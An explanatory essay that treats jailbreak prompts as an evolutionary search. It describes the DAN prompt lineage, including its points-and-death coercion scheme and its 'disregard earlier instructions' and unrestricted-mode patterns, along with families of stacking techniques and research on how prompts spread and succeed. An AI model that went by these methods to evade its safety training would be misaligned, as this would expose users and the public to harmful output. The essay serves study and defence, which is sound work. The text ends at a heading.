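# How jailbreak techniques are remixed and recombined, by users and by automated search

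## What is a jailbreak, and what is an evolutionary search?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its safety training or filters should make it refuse. People have traded jailbreaks online since chatbots reached the general public, and the best-known are the DAN family of role-play prompts. They copy one another's prompts, change the wording, combine two tricks in one prompt and pass on whatever seems to work. This process looks much like evolution, and in 2023 researchers applied the idea directly in GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, programs that start from human-written jailbreaks and repeatedly alter them and select among the results. It is harder to settle whether "evolutionary search" explains what the people were doing or only redescribes it, and answering that requires some exact vocabulary from both fields.

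### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. At that stage, the model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a recipe. It learns to refuse in later training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. People compare sample responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. If they prefer a refusal whenever someone asks for help with a crime, the model learns to refuse. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics, and the tendency can depend on how the user words the request.

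Many services also put filters around the model. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message and can block it before the main model responds. An output filter does the same to the response before the user sees it. So an attempt can fail because the input filter blocked the message, the model refused, or the output filter blocked the response. The user often can't tell which.

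A jailbreak template is a reusable text with a slot for the request. A harmless stand-in is "Answer as a retired ship's cook would: [request]", where the request could be a question about storing onions or sharpening knives. Yu and colleagues also distinguish the template from the question inserted into it. The distinction matters for any search because a template that works for one request may be useless for the next, and the templates worth copying are those that work for many requests.

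To compare templates, researchers need a score. They take a fixed set of test requests, put each into the template, send the results to the model and have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decide whether each response counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then

ASR = (requests for which the judge records a success) / (requests tested).

If the judge records 50 successes on 200 requests, the ASR is 25%. This number can change a lot depending on how many attempts each request gets and which judge is used. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, and a request counts as a success if any attempt works. The same prompt then has an expected ASR of 5% with one attempt per request, and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, with twenty. A judge that mistakes one refusal in ten for an answer will give a template that is always refused an ASR of about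 10%, and a search that keeps whatever the judge marks as a success will tend to keep these errors along with the real successes.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a method of trial and error that works on many candidate solutions at once. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea to the 1950s and give a general scheme that covers its several schools:

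1. Start with a population, the set of candidates held at one time.
2. Give each candidate a fitness, a score for how well it solves the problem.
3. Select some candidates as parents, favouring the fitter ones.
4. Make new candidates from the parents, by mutation (a change to one candidate) or by recombination, also called crossover (a new candidate from parts of two or more).
5. Score the newcomers and let them replace some of the old population.
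6. Repeat from step 3 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

This example runs the loop by hand on short strings. The target is the word BREAD, and a string's fitness is the number of letters, from 0 to 5, that match the target in the right place. The population holds four strings. In each generation, the two fittest become parents and produce four children, two by recombination and two by changing a single letter. The fittest four of the eight strings then survive.

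| Stage | String | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | BKQAX | random letters | 2 |
| Start | MREZT | random letters | 2 |
| Start | QUEWP | random letters | 1 |
| Start | HOJIK | random letters | 0 |
| Generation 1 | BREZT | B from BKQAX, REZT from MREZT | 3 |
| Generation 1 | MKQAX | the leftover parts | 1 |
| Generation 1 | MREZD | MREZT with its last letter changed | 3 |
| Generation 1 | BKQOX | BKQAX with its fourth letter changed | 1 |
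| Generation 2 | BREZD | BRE from BREZT, ZD from MREZD | 4 |
| Generation 2 | MREZT | the leftover parts | 2 |
| Generation 2 | BREAT | BREZT with its fourth letter changed | 4 |
| Generation 2 | MRLZD | MREZD with its third letter changed | 2 |

After the first generation the survivors are BREZT, MREZD, BKQAX and MREZT. After the second they are BREZD, BREAT, BREZT and MREZD, and the average fitness has gone from 1.25 to 2.5 to 3.5. One more crossover, with the cut after the fourth letter of BREAT and BREZD, would produce BREAD. (The starting strings are luckier than random letters usually are, to keep the example short.)

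Half of the eight children were worse than their parents. The changes were undirected, and only the scoring steered the search toward better candidates. Eiben and Schoenauer say that variation must be random by definition, while selection can be either deterministic or partly random. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes a simple version in which fitter candidates are more likely to be selected, but a weak one can still become a parent.

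Researchers have long disputed the value of recombination, or crossover. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, the researchers who developed genetic algorithms thought crossover essential and mutation necessary but secondary. Two other early schools didn't use crossover, and some of their members later argued that it could do harm. Eiben and Schoenauer report agreement that its value depends on the problem. Crossover helps when the parts it exchanges are meaningful, and otherwise mutation alone may be enough.

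The argument in favour is the building-block hypothesis, which Mitchell traces to John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Good solutions contain good parts, selection makes those parts common, and crossover puts them together. But crossover also breaks things up. If crossover happens with probability p and cuts a string of length L at one random point, then a pattern whose first and last fixed letters lie d places apart survives with a probability of at least

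1 − p × d / (L − 1).

A five-letter string can be cut in four places. Only one of those cuts separates the neighbours R and E, but all four separate the B at the start from the D at the end. If p is 1, the first pair survives at least three-quarters of the time, while the second has no guaranteed chance of surviving. Parts that are close together are therefore more likely to stay together than parts that are far apart. Mitchell adds that the theory built on this formula relies on assumptions that may not hold for real algorithms.

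### Getting stuck

In the BREAD example, there is always a single change that raises the score, so the search eventually reaches the target. Most problems don't guarantee this. Suppose that only English words may survive, and that the search changes one letter at a time and accepts only changes that raise the score. If it reaches BLEND, which scores 3, it stops there, because the two changes that would help give BREND and BLEAD, and neither is a word. BLEND is a local optimum, a candidate with nothing better within one step, though something better exists further away. One path from BLEND to BREAD goes through BLOND, BLOOD, BROOD and BROAD, but its first step lowers the score from 3 to 2. Recombination can reach BREAD in one step if the population contains a suitable partner. For example, cutting BLEND and TREAD after the first letter and joining B to READ gives BREAD.

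This is why a search keeps a varied population, but every test of an unpromising candidate could have been used to improve the best one. Computer scientists call trying new regions exploration, and searching near what already works exploitation. Selection favours exploitation because it removes variety each time it runs. After two generations in the table, all four survivors have RE in the middle and three have a useless Z in fourth place. If that continues, the population becomes near-copies of one candidate, which Eiben and Schoenauer call premature convergence. The search then still has to test many candidates but no longer benefits from variety. Yu and colleagues describe the same risk for jailbreak templates. A search that finds one successful template early may keep returning to its lineage, the chain of prompts derived from it, and miss better ones elsewhere.

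High fitness can also be specific to the tests used to measure it. Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated bargaining game. Each of forty runs evolved a population of twenty strategies over fifty generations, scoring them by their results against eight fixed, human-designed opponents. The search often found strategies that substantially outscored TIT FOR TAT, the simple rule that had won Axelrod's earlier tournaments. But the best of them exploited particular weaknesses in several of the eight opponents, and Mitchell warns that they might not do well against others. The equivalent for jailbreaks is transfer, which means that a prompt works on a model or request it was not developed on. A search that scores prompts against a single model gives no reason to expect them to transfer.

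Evolutionary searches are attractive for attacking chatbots because they need little information about the target. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* that such a search needs only a fitness value for each candidate, so it can work on a system that shows outsiders only its responses. Their survey covers both attacks and defences built with evolutionary methods.

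### From random noise to guided fuzzing

GPTFuzzer took its design from a different tradition, software testing. Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping those that reveal new faults. The earliest version used random inputs instead. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, report that it began on a stormy night, when one of them was working over a telephone line and the rain put stray characters into his commands. They were surprised that the noise crashed basic programs. They wrote a generator of random characters, called it fuzz, and ran it against 88 standard utilities on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On each version, between a quarter and a third of the utilities they tested crashed or hung. The generator didn't use the results of one test to produce the next, so the method involved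 no selection or inheritance.

Most random input fails a program's first check and never reaches the code behind it. Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in 2013, and *Registered Report: Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* places it at the centre of later fuzzing research. AFL gets further than random input by adding feedback. The user supplies one or more existing inputs, called seeds, to start the search. AFL takes a seed from its queue, mutates it many times and runs the target program on each result, while added code records which branches of the program the input reached. If a mutated input reaches a new branch, or markedly changes how often a branch runs, AFL adds it to the queue as a seed for later rounds. It discards the other mutated inputs. AFL's documentation describes this as brute force coupled with a genetic algorithm, and the later rounds include splicing two inputs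 together, which is recombination.

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski started AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, with a text file containing the word "hello" as the only seed. The program rejected the file. Then a mutation set the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG. The program still rejected the input, but by a slightly different internal path, so AFL kept that version. A mutation of it soon got the second byte right. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs, the search produced a valid image, which was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

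It worked because the search could detect each small step of progress, much as it could with the BREAD score. In the same post, Zalewski shows that the method fails when a program compares a whole password in a single operation. An input with all but one character right then gets the same result as a completely wrong one, so the search has no partial progress to build on.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation of AFL's successor, compares fuzzing with and without feedback. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code in GNU patch, while AFL's guided search reached 1,765 with a comparable number of runs. In a second experiment, the starting file was already valid and the fuzzer made only simple, orderly changes. The gap was much smaller, with blind fuzzing reaching 1,101 blocks and guided search 1,452. The two experiments differ in more than the starting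 file, so they can't isolate its effect, but the second shows how far even blind changes can go from a good start. Anyone who begins with a working jailbreak has a similarly good start.

A chatbot is a harder target by comparison. An outsider can see only the response, not which internal path the prompt took, and two flat refusals may look identical even if one prompt came much closer to working. A search for jailbreaks therefore has to get partial credit from another source or do without it.

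### What an evolutionary explanation would have to show

The habits of jailbreaking communities are easy to describe in terms of evolutionary search. Prompts are the population, edits are mutations, stacking (using several techniques in one prompt) resembles recombination, and copying acts as selection. But the same description fits home cooking, or any other craft in which people borrow and adjust, so it is weak evidence that jailbreaking works like an evolutionary search. To count as an explanation, it has to account for something that "clever people worked on a problem" leaves out.

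AFL's documentation calls its mutations "nominally blind". The JPEG search took several hundred million runs to produce one blank grey image, and all the direction came from selection. When a user understands why a refusal happens and writes a prompt to get around it, the improvement comes from the user's insight, though selection may still decide whose prompt spreads. Whether users' remixing counts as evolutionary search therefore depends on how much of the gain from one prompt to the next comes from insight and how much from discarding failures. It also depends on whether the prompts show signs of selection, such as long lineages, shrinking variety and a close fit to the one model on which people tried them.

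## What do users combine when they stack techniques?

Stacking can only resemble recombination if prompts have parts that users can move from one prompt to another. Five families of technique cover much of what people share online: role-play, hypothetical or fictional framing, encodings, language switching, and demands on the form of the answer. Each family mainly changes one part of the prompt and leaves the request alone. The table shows this with a harmless request, how to store onions.

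| Family | Part it changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Speaker | A retired ship's cook gives the answer |
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | Situation | The question comes up in a story about a long voyage |
| Encoding | Spelling | "Onions" appears backwards, as "snoino" |
| Language switching | Language | The question is in Welsh |
| Demand on the form of the answer | Reply | The answer must be a four-line poem |

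### Why these changes can affect refusal

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposes two general reasons why the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. Refusal training uses far fewer examples than the general training before it, so a model may understand harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Researchers still repeat this explanation, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a hypothesis and cautions that the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood.

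Role-play asks the model to answer as someone else. A chat model normally answers as an assistant, and refusing is part of how that assistant behaves, so a change of speaker may weaken the refusals too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some direct evidence. It measures how close a model's internal activity is to its default assistant persona. In one example, a jailbreak cast the model Qwen as a dealer in inside information. The measure dropped after Qwen began answering unethical requests, and ordinary how-to questions later brought it back up. When the researchers kept the internal activity within its usual range, Qwen still took on the role but refused the requests or steered towards ethical alternatives. This was one jailbreak on one model, but it is better evidence than the drop alone because changing the internal activity changed the answers.

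Hypothetical or fictional framing puts the request in a different situation, such as a story, a thought experiment or a research project. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a prompt as X = S(G, F), where G is the goal and F is the framing, and compares this with how people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In this account, the payoffs of doing the task depend on the goal and the weights on those payoffs depend on the framing, so a new framing can reverse a refusal even though the task is the same. The equation is a way of describing the problem and doesn't measure how any model decides. Developers can't solve the problem by having the model refuse all fiction about crime, because most of it is harmless.

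Users can encode a request by writing it in a cipher, a code or altered characters. This is the clearest case of mismatched generalization, since the model may have learned the code in its general training without any examples of refusals written in it. The filters around the model can have a similar gap. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of such filters, groups encoding with translation and rephrasing because all three can turn a prompt into something a filter doesn't recognise. An encoding is only useful if the main model can decode it, and a weaker model may produce nonsense.

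Language switching works much like encoding, but uses a real language instead of a code. *DecipherGuard* attributes the weakness to filters whose training didn't cover all languages equally well. A user can switch the language of the request, the reply or both, so this family overlaps with demands on the form of the answer.

Those demands set the layout, length or opening of the reply, or rule out certain kinds of response. *Jailbroken* attributes their effect to competing objectives. Developers penalise a model for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction about form usually looks harmless by itself. The opening can matter more than the rest because the model writes the reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it.

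### How the families fit into one prompt

Users can combine these families in one prompt because choosing an option from one usually leaves the others open. Someone could ask, in Welsh, for a four-line poem in which a ship's cook in a story explains how to store "snoino" ("onions" spelled backwards). The families aren't fully independent. A character usually implies a situation, so those two often appear together, and a model that struggles with the reversed spelling may ignore the request for a poem.

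A simple count shows how quickly the possibilities grow. Suppose each of the five parts has four options, plus "none". That gives

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁵ = 3,125

combinations. One of them uses no technique, 20 use a single technique, and the remaining 3,104 are stacks. If somebody invents a fifth character for the role-play part, the total rises to 6 × 5⁴ = 3,750, so one new idea adds 625 combinations. A person testing one combination a minute on a single request would need about 52 hours to try the original 3,125 once each. These are possible attempts, of course, and many of them would be useless or unintelligible.

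For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, assembled 67 building blocks for testing models. They sort the blocks by function: 23 carry the request, 21 add support around it, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. Switching each of the 21 supporting blocks on or off gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. Across all the blocks, Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million variants, even after excluding invalid combinations and allowing at most one transformation at a time.

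This is still tiny compared with the number of possible texts. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put that number at about 10²⁵⁰ for texts of only 50 tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) with a vocabulary of 100,000. They study prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider's text overrides the instructions that an application or its user has given the model. They expect small rewordings of an attack to stay close to the original, and attacks built in different ways to be separated by gaps that a local search rarely crosses. If that also holds for jailbreaks, swapping whole techniques could move a search out of a local optimum when rewording would not.

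*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that a stack could succeed where its parts fail, because a model may have learned to resist each technique separately while its safety training did not prepare it for the combination. This follows from mismatched generalization, but it needs a test that compares the stack with its parts.

### How researchers have classified real prompts

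Estimates of how often people stack techniques depend heavily on how researchers label the prompts. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this labeling in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, using 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing technical report. They then compared results, merged or added patterns, and reclassified the prompts until they agreed. They ended up with ten patterns in three broad types, and could assign several patterns to one prompt.

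"Pretending", which covers role-play and some kinds of framing, appeared in 97.44% of the prompts. "Privilege escalation", which presents the model as running in a mode without its usual limits, appeared in 17.96%. "Attention shifting", which turns the request into another task such as translation, appeared in 6.41%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some prompts used more than one type. Liu and colleagues report that 77.6% of the prompts used only pretending and that just two didn't use it, so about a fifth combined pretending with another type.

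Counting by their ten narrower patterns gives a very different result. The number of tests they report for each pattern implies that 70 of the 78 prompts used character role-play and 62 used "assumed responsibility", which gets the model to take responsibility for its own answers. At least 54 prompts (70 + 62 − 78), or 69%, therefore used both. The ten patterns account for 156 labels in total, an average of two per prompt. So the share of stacked prompts in this one collection is either about 20% or at least 69%, depending on whether two kinds of pretending count as two techniques.

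Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, used a larger sample and a stricter rule. (This is a different Yu from the one behind GPTFuzzer.) They collected 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. Three researchers read the prompts independently and settled on a shared set of definitions, and two coders then applied it. The coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals

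(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The coders clearly applied the definitions consistently, though that can't show that these were the right definitions.

Each prompt in this scheme has one main category:

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation (the model imitates another AI or a changed version of itself) | 218 | 49% |
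| Role play | 141 | 31% |
| Structured response | 42 | 9% |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 8% |
| Disguised intent | 10 | 2% |

Only the hybrids, about 8%, count as combinations. That is much lower than either figure from Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that people had stopped stacking. If a prompt asks the model to imitate another AI and also makes demands on its answers, a coder who can give only one label may reasonably treat the imitation as the main strategy, and the demands are then not counted.

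Interviews show a wider range of what people try, but don't provide percentages. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each for further names. They used grounded theory, building categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They tagged passages in the transcripts and grouped the tags into 12 strategies containing 35 techniques. The list goes well beyond the five families. It includes persuasion, as well as actions outside the prompt, such as regenerating a response or starting a fresh conversation.

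Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting participants, because they wanted to find the range of methods, not how common each was. They describe one person who planned combinations as a spreadsheet, with attack methods on one axis and characteristics such as race, gender and age on the other. These combinations pair techniques with topics rather than with other techniques, but they show that at least one person explored combinations systematically.

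In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) labelled whole conversations rather than single prompts, and used their own set of labels. They asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions, and collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. They labelled these by hand using seven families of techniques, grouped by how the techniques are supposed to work, and matched many of their categories to those in earlier classifications. One family covers methods that build up over several messages, which a collection of single prompts would miss.

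This scheme has no "hybrid" category because each conversation gets every label that applies. Most conversations got more than one. Labels from the seven families were applied 2,296 times in total, or about 1.7 times per conversation. The DAN prompts are labeled as both fictional framing and conflicting goals, while a scheme with one label per prompt would record only one of these. Damianakis and Psounis also allow several labels and also find that attacks usually combine techniques, though they deliberately left out collections devoted to jailbreaks.

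Researchers even classify the same technique differently. Liu and colleagues file translation under attention shifting, Yu and colleagues file it under structured response, and Giarrusso and colleagues treat a change of language as a kind of encoding. A prompt that counts as a stack in one scheme can therefore be a single technique in another. Many jailbreak attempts seem to contain more than one recognisable technique, but no single percentage would mean the same thing across these studies.

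### Why common stacks may contain useless parts

The popularity of stacking does not show that it works. For that, stacks would have to be more common among successes than among failures, and public collections are poor sources of failures. Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from a site for sharing jailbreaks, and Yu and colleagues removed prompts with negative votes. The student conversations do include failures. Most attempts in them had several labels, but only 185 of 1,364 (13.6%) succeeded, so many of the failures must have been stacks too.

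The best pair of techniques in that study succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with an average of 13.6%, but the difference could be due to chance. A pair with only the average success rate would do at least that well about one time in twenty, and Giarrusso and colleagues chose this pair because it had the best result of many.

Copying can make a useless part common. Suppose a prompt works because of its role-play, and someone adds a demand that the answer rhyme. The prompt still works, so other people copy both parts. Replies vary between attempts, so finding out that the rhyme does nothing would take repeated tests without it, while leaving it in adds only one line of text. Biologists call the equivalent effect in genes hitchhiking, where a gene that doesn't help its carrier spreads because it sits close to a useful one. Users may also have little idea which part makes a prompt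 work. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues compared the available techniques to a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents.

Collections of prompts can exaggerate this further. Yu and colleagues kept the different versions of prompts such as DAN, which makes sense for a study of variety. But a part that appears in fifty versions of one prompt counts fifty times, even if only one person chose to include it.

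Removing parts one at a time is more informative. Yu and colleagues did this with the most effective prompt in their collection, testing the altered versions on requests for misinformation. Changing the name of the model's character made little difference, which fits their observation that many DAN variants differ only in that name and perform about equally well. Removing the statements about the character's attitude, or those about not refusing, cut the success rate by almost half. A demand for detail affected how detailed the answers were more than whether the model refused. These results come from a single prompt chosen for its success, so the importance of each part could easily differ in other prompts.

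Prompt length is also weak evidence. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a prompt's length and its success rate on ChatGPT, and concluded that longer and more complex prompts could help, but that correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in success. Length is also a poor measure of how many techniques a prompt uses, since the hybrid prompts were shorter on average (318 words) than the virtual-AI prompts (359).

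Adding parts can also make a jailbreak less effective. In the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, the least successful pattern wrapped the request in a computer program, and ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question in it. Timm and colleagues found in 2026 that random combinations often included parts that made no difference or lowered the success rate, and that human experts tended to leave those parts out.

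## How do users copy, alter and select jailbreak prompts?

Users numbered the DAN prompts like software releases, so individual parts of a jailbreak can be traced from one prompt to the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a month someone had posted the original DAN prompt on Reddit, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. Other users began patching it almost at once.

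### The DAN versions

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates version 1.0 of the DAN prompt to 15 December 2022. That version already combined several techniques: it cast ChatGPT as an AI without the usual rules, asked for two answers to each question (one normal, one in character), and set a phrase for the user to type if ChatGPT dropped the role. A different user posted version 2.0 the next day to fix problems with the first. The writer of version 2.5 was among those who noticed that certain words in the prompt made ChatGPT break character, which gave people a reason to remove wording as well as add it.

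The patches also became harsher. Version 3.0 appeared on 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI was acting against jailbreaks. Version 5.0, from 4 February, added a points system. The prompt told ChatGPT that it started with 35 points, would lose four each time it failed to answer in character, and would die if it ran out.

According to Know Your Meme, the creator of version 5.0 said that its prompt was modelled on the opening of version 2.0, with a number of changes. The lineage therefore seems to skip at least version 3.0, although the versions are numbered as if each came from the one before. Such statements are valuable because they record what somebody copied, which the wording of two prompts can only suggest.

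By 6 February, Reddit users were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse the name DAN, and whether they needed other names. Changing the character's name made little difference in the test of a single prompt described earlier, so a new name probably didn't weaken the prompt. If OpenAI was blocking the old name, changing it could have become useful in February even though it had no value in January.

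Liu and colleagues later tested four versions on 40 requests, five times each. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of its 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196, version 8.6 in 197 and version 9.0 in all 200. The tests took place after OpenAI had begun to block older versions, which is how Liu and colleagues explain 5.0's low score. The figures therefore can't show how well 5.0 worked when it was new, or how much later versions improved on it.

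Ten of the 40 requests concerned political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered every time, with or without a jailbreak. Excluding those 50 attempts per version widens the gap between version 5.0, which succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%), and version 7.0, which succeeded in 146 of 150 (97%). Nearly all the gain came between those two versions, which left very little room for improvement in 8.6 and 9.0.

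### How prompts spread and changed

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

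That agreement depends on a broad definition. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) went through 2,674 distinct prompts from the same data and kept only about a third as jailbreaks that would work with different requests. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one kind of explicit content. The 1,405 prompts probably include many such stories too, so not all of them are jailbreak templates in the sense used here.

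To find prompts with shared text, Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 with one another, which makes nearly a million pairs. They used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text).

For example, turning "Answer as a ship's cook" into "Answer as a ship's doctor" takes four edits, and the longer text has 25 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links within them and few between them. It found 131 groups, of which 11 contained nine or more prompts.

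This method is good at finding lightly edited copies, but it can miss recombination. Suppose somebody pastes a complete 500-character prompt into a new one of 1,500 characters. The edit distance is at least 1,000, so the similarity by this formula is at most 0.33 and the two prompts get no direct link, even though one contains the whole of the other. Joining two equally long prompts end to end gives a similarity of at most 0.5 with each, which also isn't enough. The groups therefore say more about small edits than about stacking. (Similar wording doesn't prove descent either, since two people may have copied from a third.)

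The "Basic" group contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Shen and colleagues found that 39 accounts posted these prompts between 8 January and 11 October 2023, with an average length of 426 tokens. Their collection missed the first three weeks of DAN's history on Reddit. The group's most typical prompt is among the clearest cases of mutation in these collections. It has a points system much like the one in version 5.0, but it starts with 10 points instead of 35, takes away five for a refusal and gives five back for an answer.

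Prompts in the "Advanced" group average 934 tokens, more than twice as many as those in the "Basic" group. They tell ChatGPT to disregard earlier instructions, claim that it has a special mode with fewer limits, give a false reason why it wouldn't know about that mode, and require it to make up an answer if it doesn't have a real one. Prompts in other groups use different approaches, such as a second character who always contradicts the first, or a fictional world containing the rest of the prompt. Because the clustering put "Basic" and "Advanced" in separate groups, the difference in length doesn't measure how much one lineage grew.

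Jailbreaks got longer over the year. They averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text in response to refusals. It isn't clear that the extra text helped, because the correlation between length and attack success rate among the 55 prompts tested from the large groups was only 0.156 and not statistically significant.

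Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing, but one person can have several accounts, so the true number of regular contributors may be higher. Twenty-eight accounts were active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. If those were all different prompts, these accounts contributed about 250 of the 1,405, or 18%. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as newer models came out.

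New families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. The "Anarchy" group spread much more slowly, taking 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. This may have been because users explicitly asked others in Discord comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection and keep the prompts working.

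### How votes, comments and reposts selected prompts

On the website Jailbreak Chat, each prompt had a visible score based on users' votes. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, then a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the site in early 2023 to gather prompts he had seen on Reddit and elsewhere. In his launch note on Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat* page, he advertised voting and easy copying and pasting. According to Piet and colleagues, submitted prompts went on the site after a brief check, and logged-in users could vote them up or down and change their votes later. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, highest first.

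Net votes are a poor measure of how often a prompt works. Suppose 100 people try one prompt and it works for 70 of them, while 1,000 people try another and it works for 550. If everyone upvotes a prompt that worked for them and downvotes one that didn't, the scores are 70 − 30 = 40 and 550 − 450 = 100. The second prompt ranks higher despite working less often, and its higher rank will bring it more users.

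Votes can also be out of date. If a prompt has 500 net votes when an update stops it from working, its score won't fall to zero until it gets 500 more new downvotes than new upvotes. Users can withdraw their old votes, but those who have moved on to another prompt have little reason to come back to the site and do so.

Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people might have chosen on each day from late February to late December 2023. They assumed that novices choose a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, and that experienced users choose one with a probability proportional to how quickly its net votes are rising. This table applies the two rules to three harmless templates.

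| Template | Net votes | Votes gained today | Chance a novice chooses it | Chance an experienced user chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's cook | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Poet | 30 | 5 | 30% | 25% |
| Gardener | 10 | 15 | 10% | 75% |

Genetic algorithms often select parents in the same way, with a probability proportional to fitness. When Piet and colleagues applied their rules to votes on 76 prompts from 188 archived copies of the site, one prompt after another came to dominate the simulated choices. The simulation used real votes but assumed the two kinds of user, so it shows how the leading prompt could have changed over time, not which prompts people actually copied.

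Comments are more informative than votes because a commenter can mention which request failed, on which model and when. Shen and colleagues found that the discussion under a jailbreak was often about whether it worked. Users also select prompts by reposting them, since a prompt that nobody copies soon disappears from view. On average, the 11 large groups spread to seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, compared with two sources, two accounts and 42 days for the smaller groups. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the prompts that work, but some of the difference is due to size alone, because a group of two or three prompts has few chances to appear in many places.

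They also tested how well the prompts worked, which lets us check that suggestion. From each large group they took the earliest prompt, the latest, the most typical and two at random, 55 in total. They combined each prompt with 390 requests and tried each combination five times, making 107,250 attempts per model. They counted a response as a success if it answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the topic. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. These are the results for three versions of GPT-3.5.

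| Measure | Large groups (55 prompts) | Smaller groups (129 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR, March 2023 version | 0.685 | 0.644 |
| Prompts with an ASR above 0.8, March version | 67% | 39% |
| Prompts with an ASR above 0.95, March version | 27% | 12% |
| Average ASR, June 2023 version | 0.671 | 0.614 |
| Average ASR, November 2023 version | 0.103 | 0.162 |
| ASR of the best prompt, November version | 0.477 | 0.867 |

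On the March version, prompts from large groups were much more likely than less popular ones to have an ASR above 0.8. But the two sets had similar average ASRs, and 16 of the 129 less popular prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Two of the most recent large groups, "Exception" and "Narrative", were not necessarily more effective than older ones, so the results don't support the idea that each new family improved on those before it. The test is slightly unfair to recent prompts, though, because users may have written them for later versions of ChatGPT than the March version it used.

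Jailbreaks sometimes reduced the share of requests that were answered. The March version answered 96.7% of requests about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one. In one case ChatGPT took on its assigned character so thoroughly that it declined to write campaign emails because they had nothing to do with the character's purpose. A user who tried only requests that suited the character would not have seen this problem.

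### How updates changed which prompts worked

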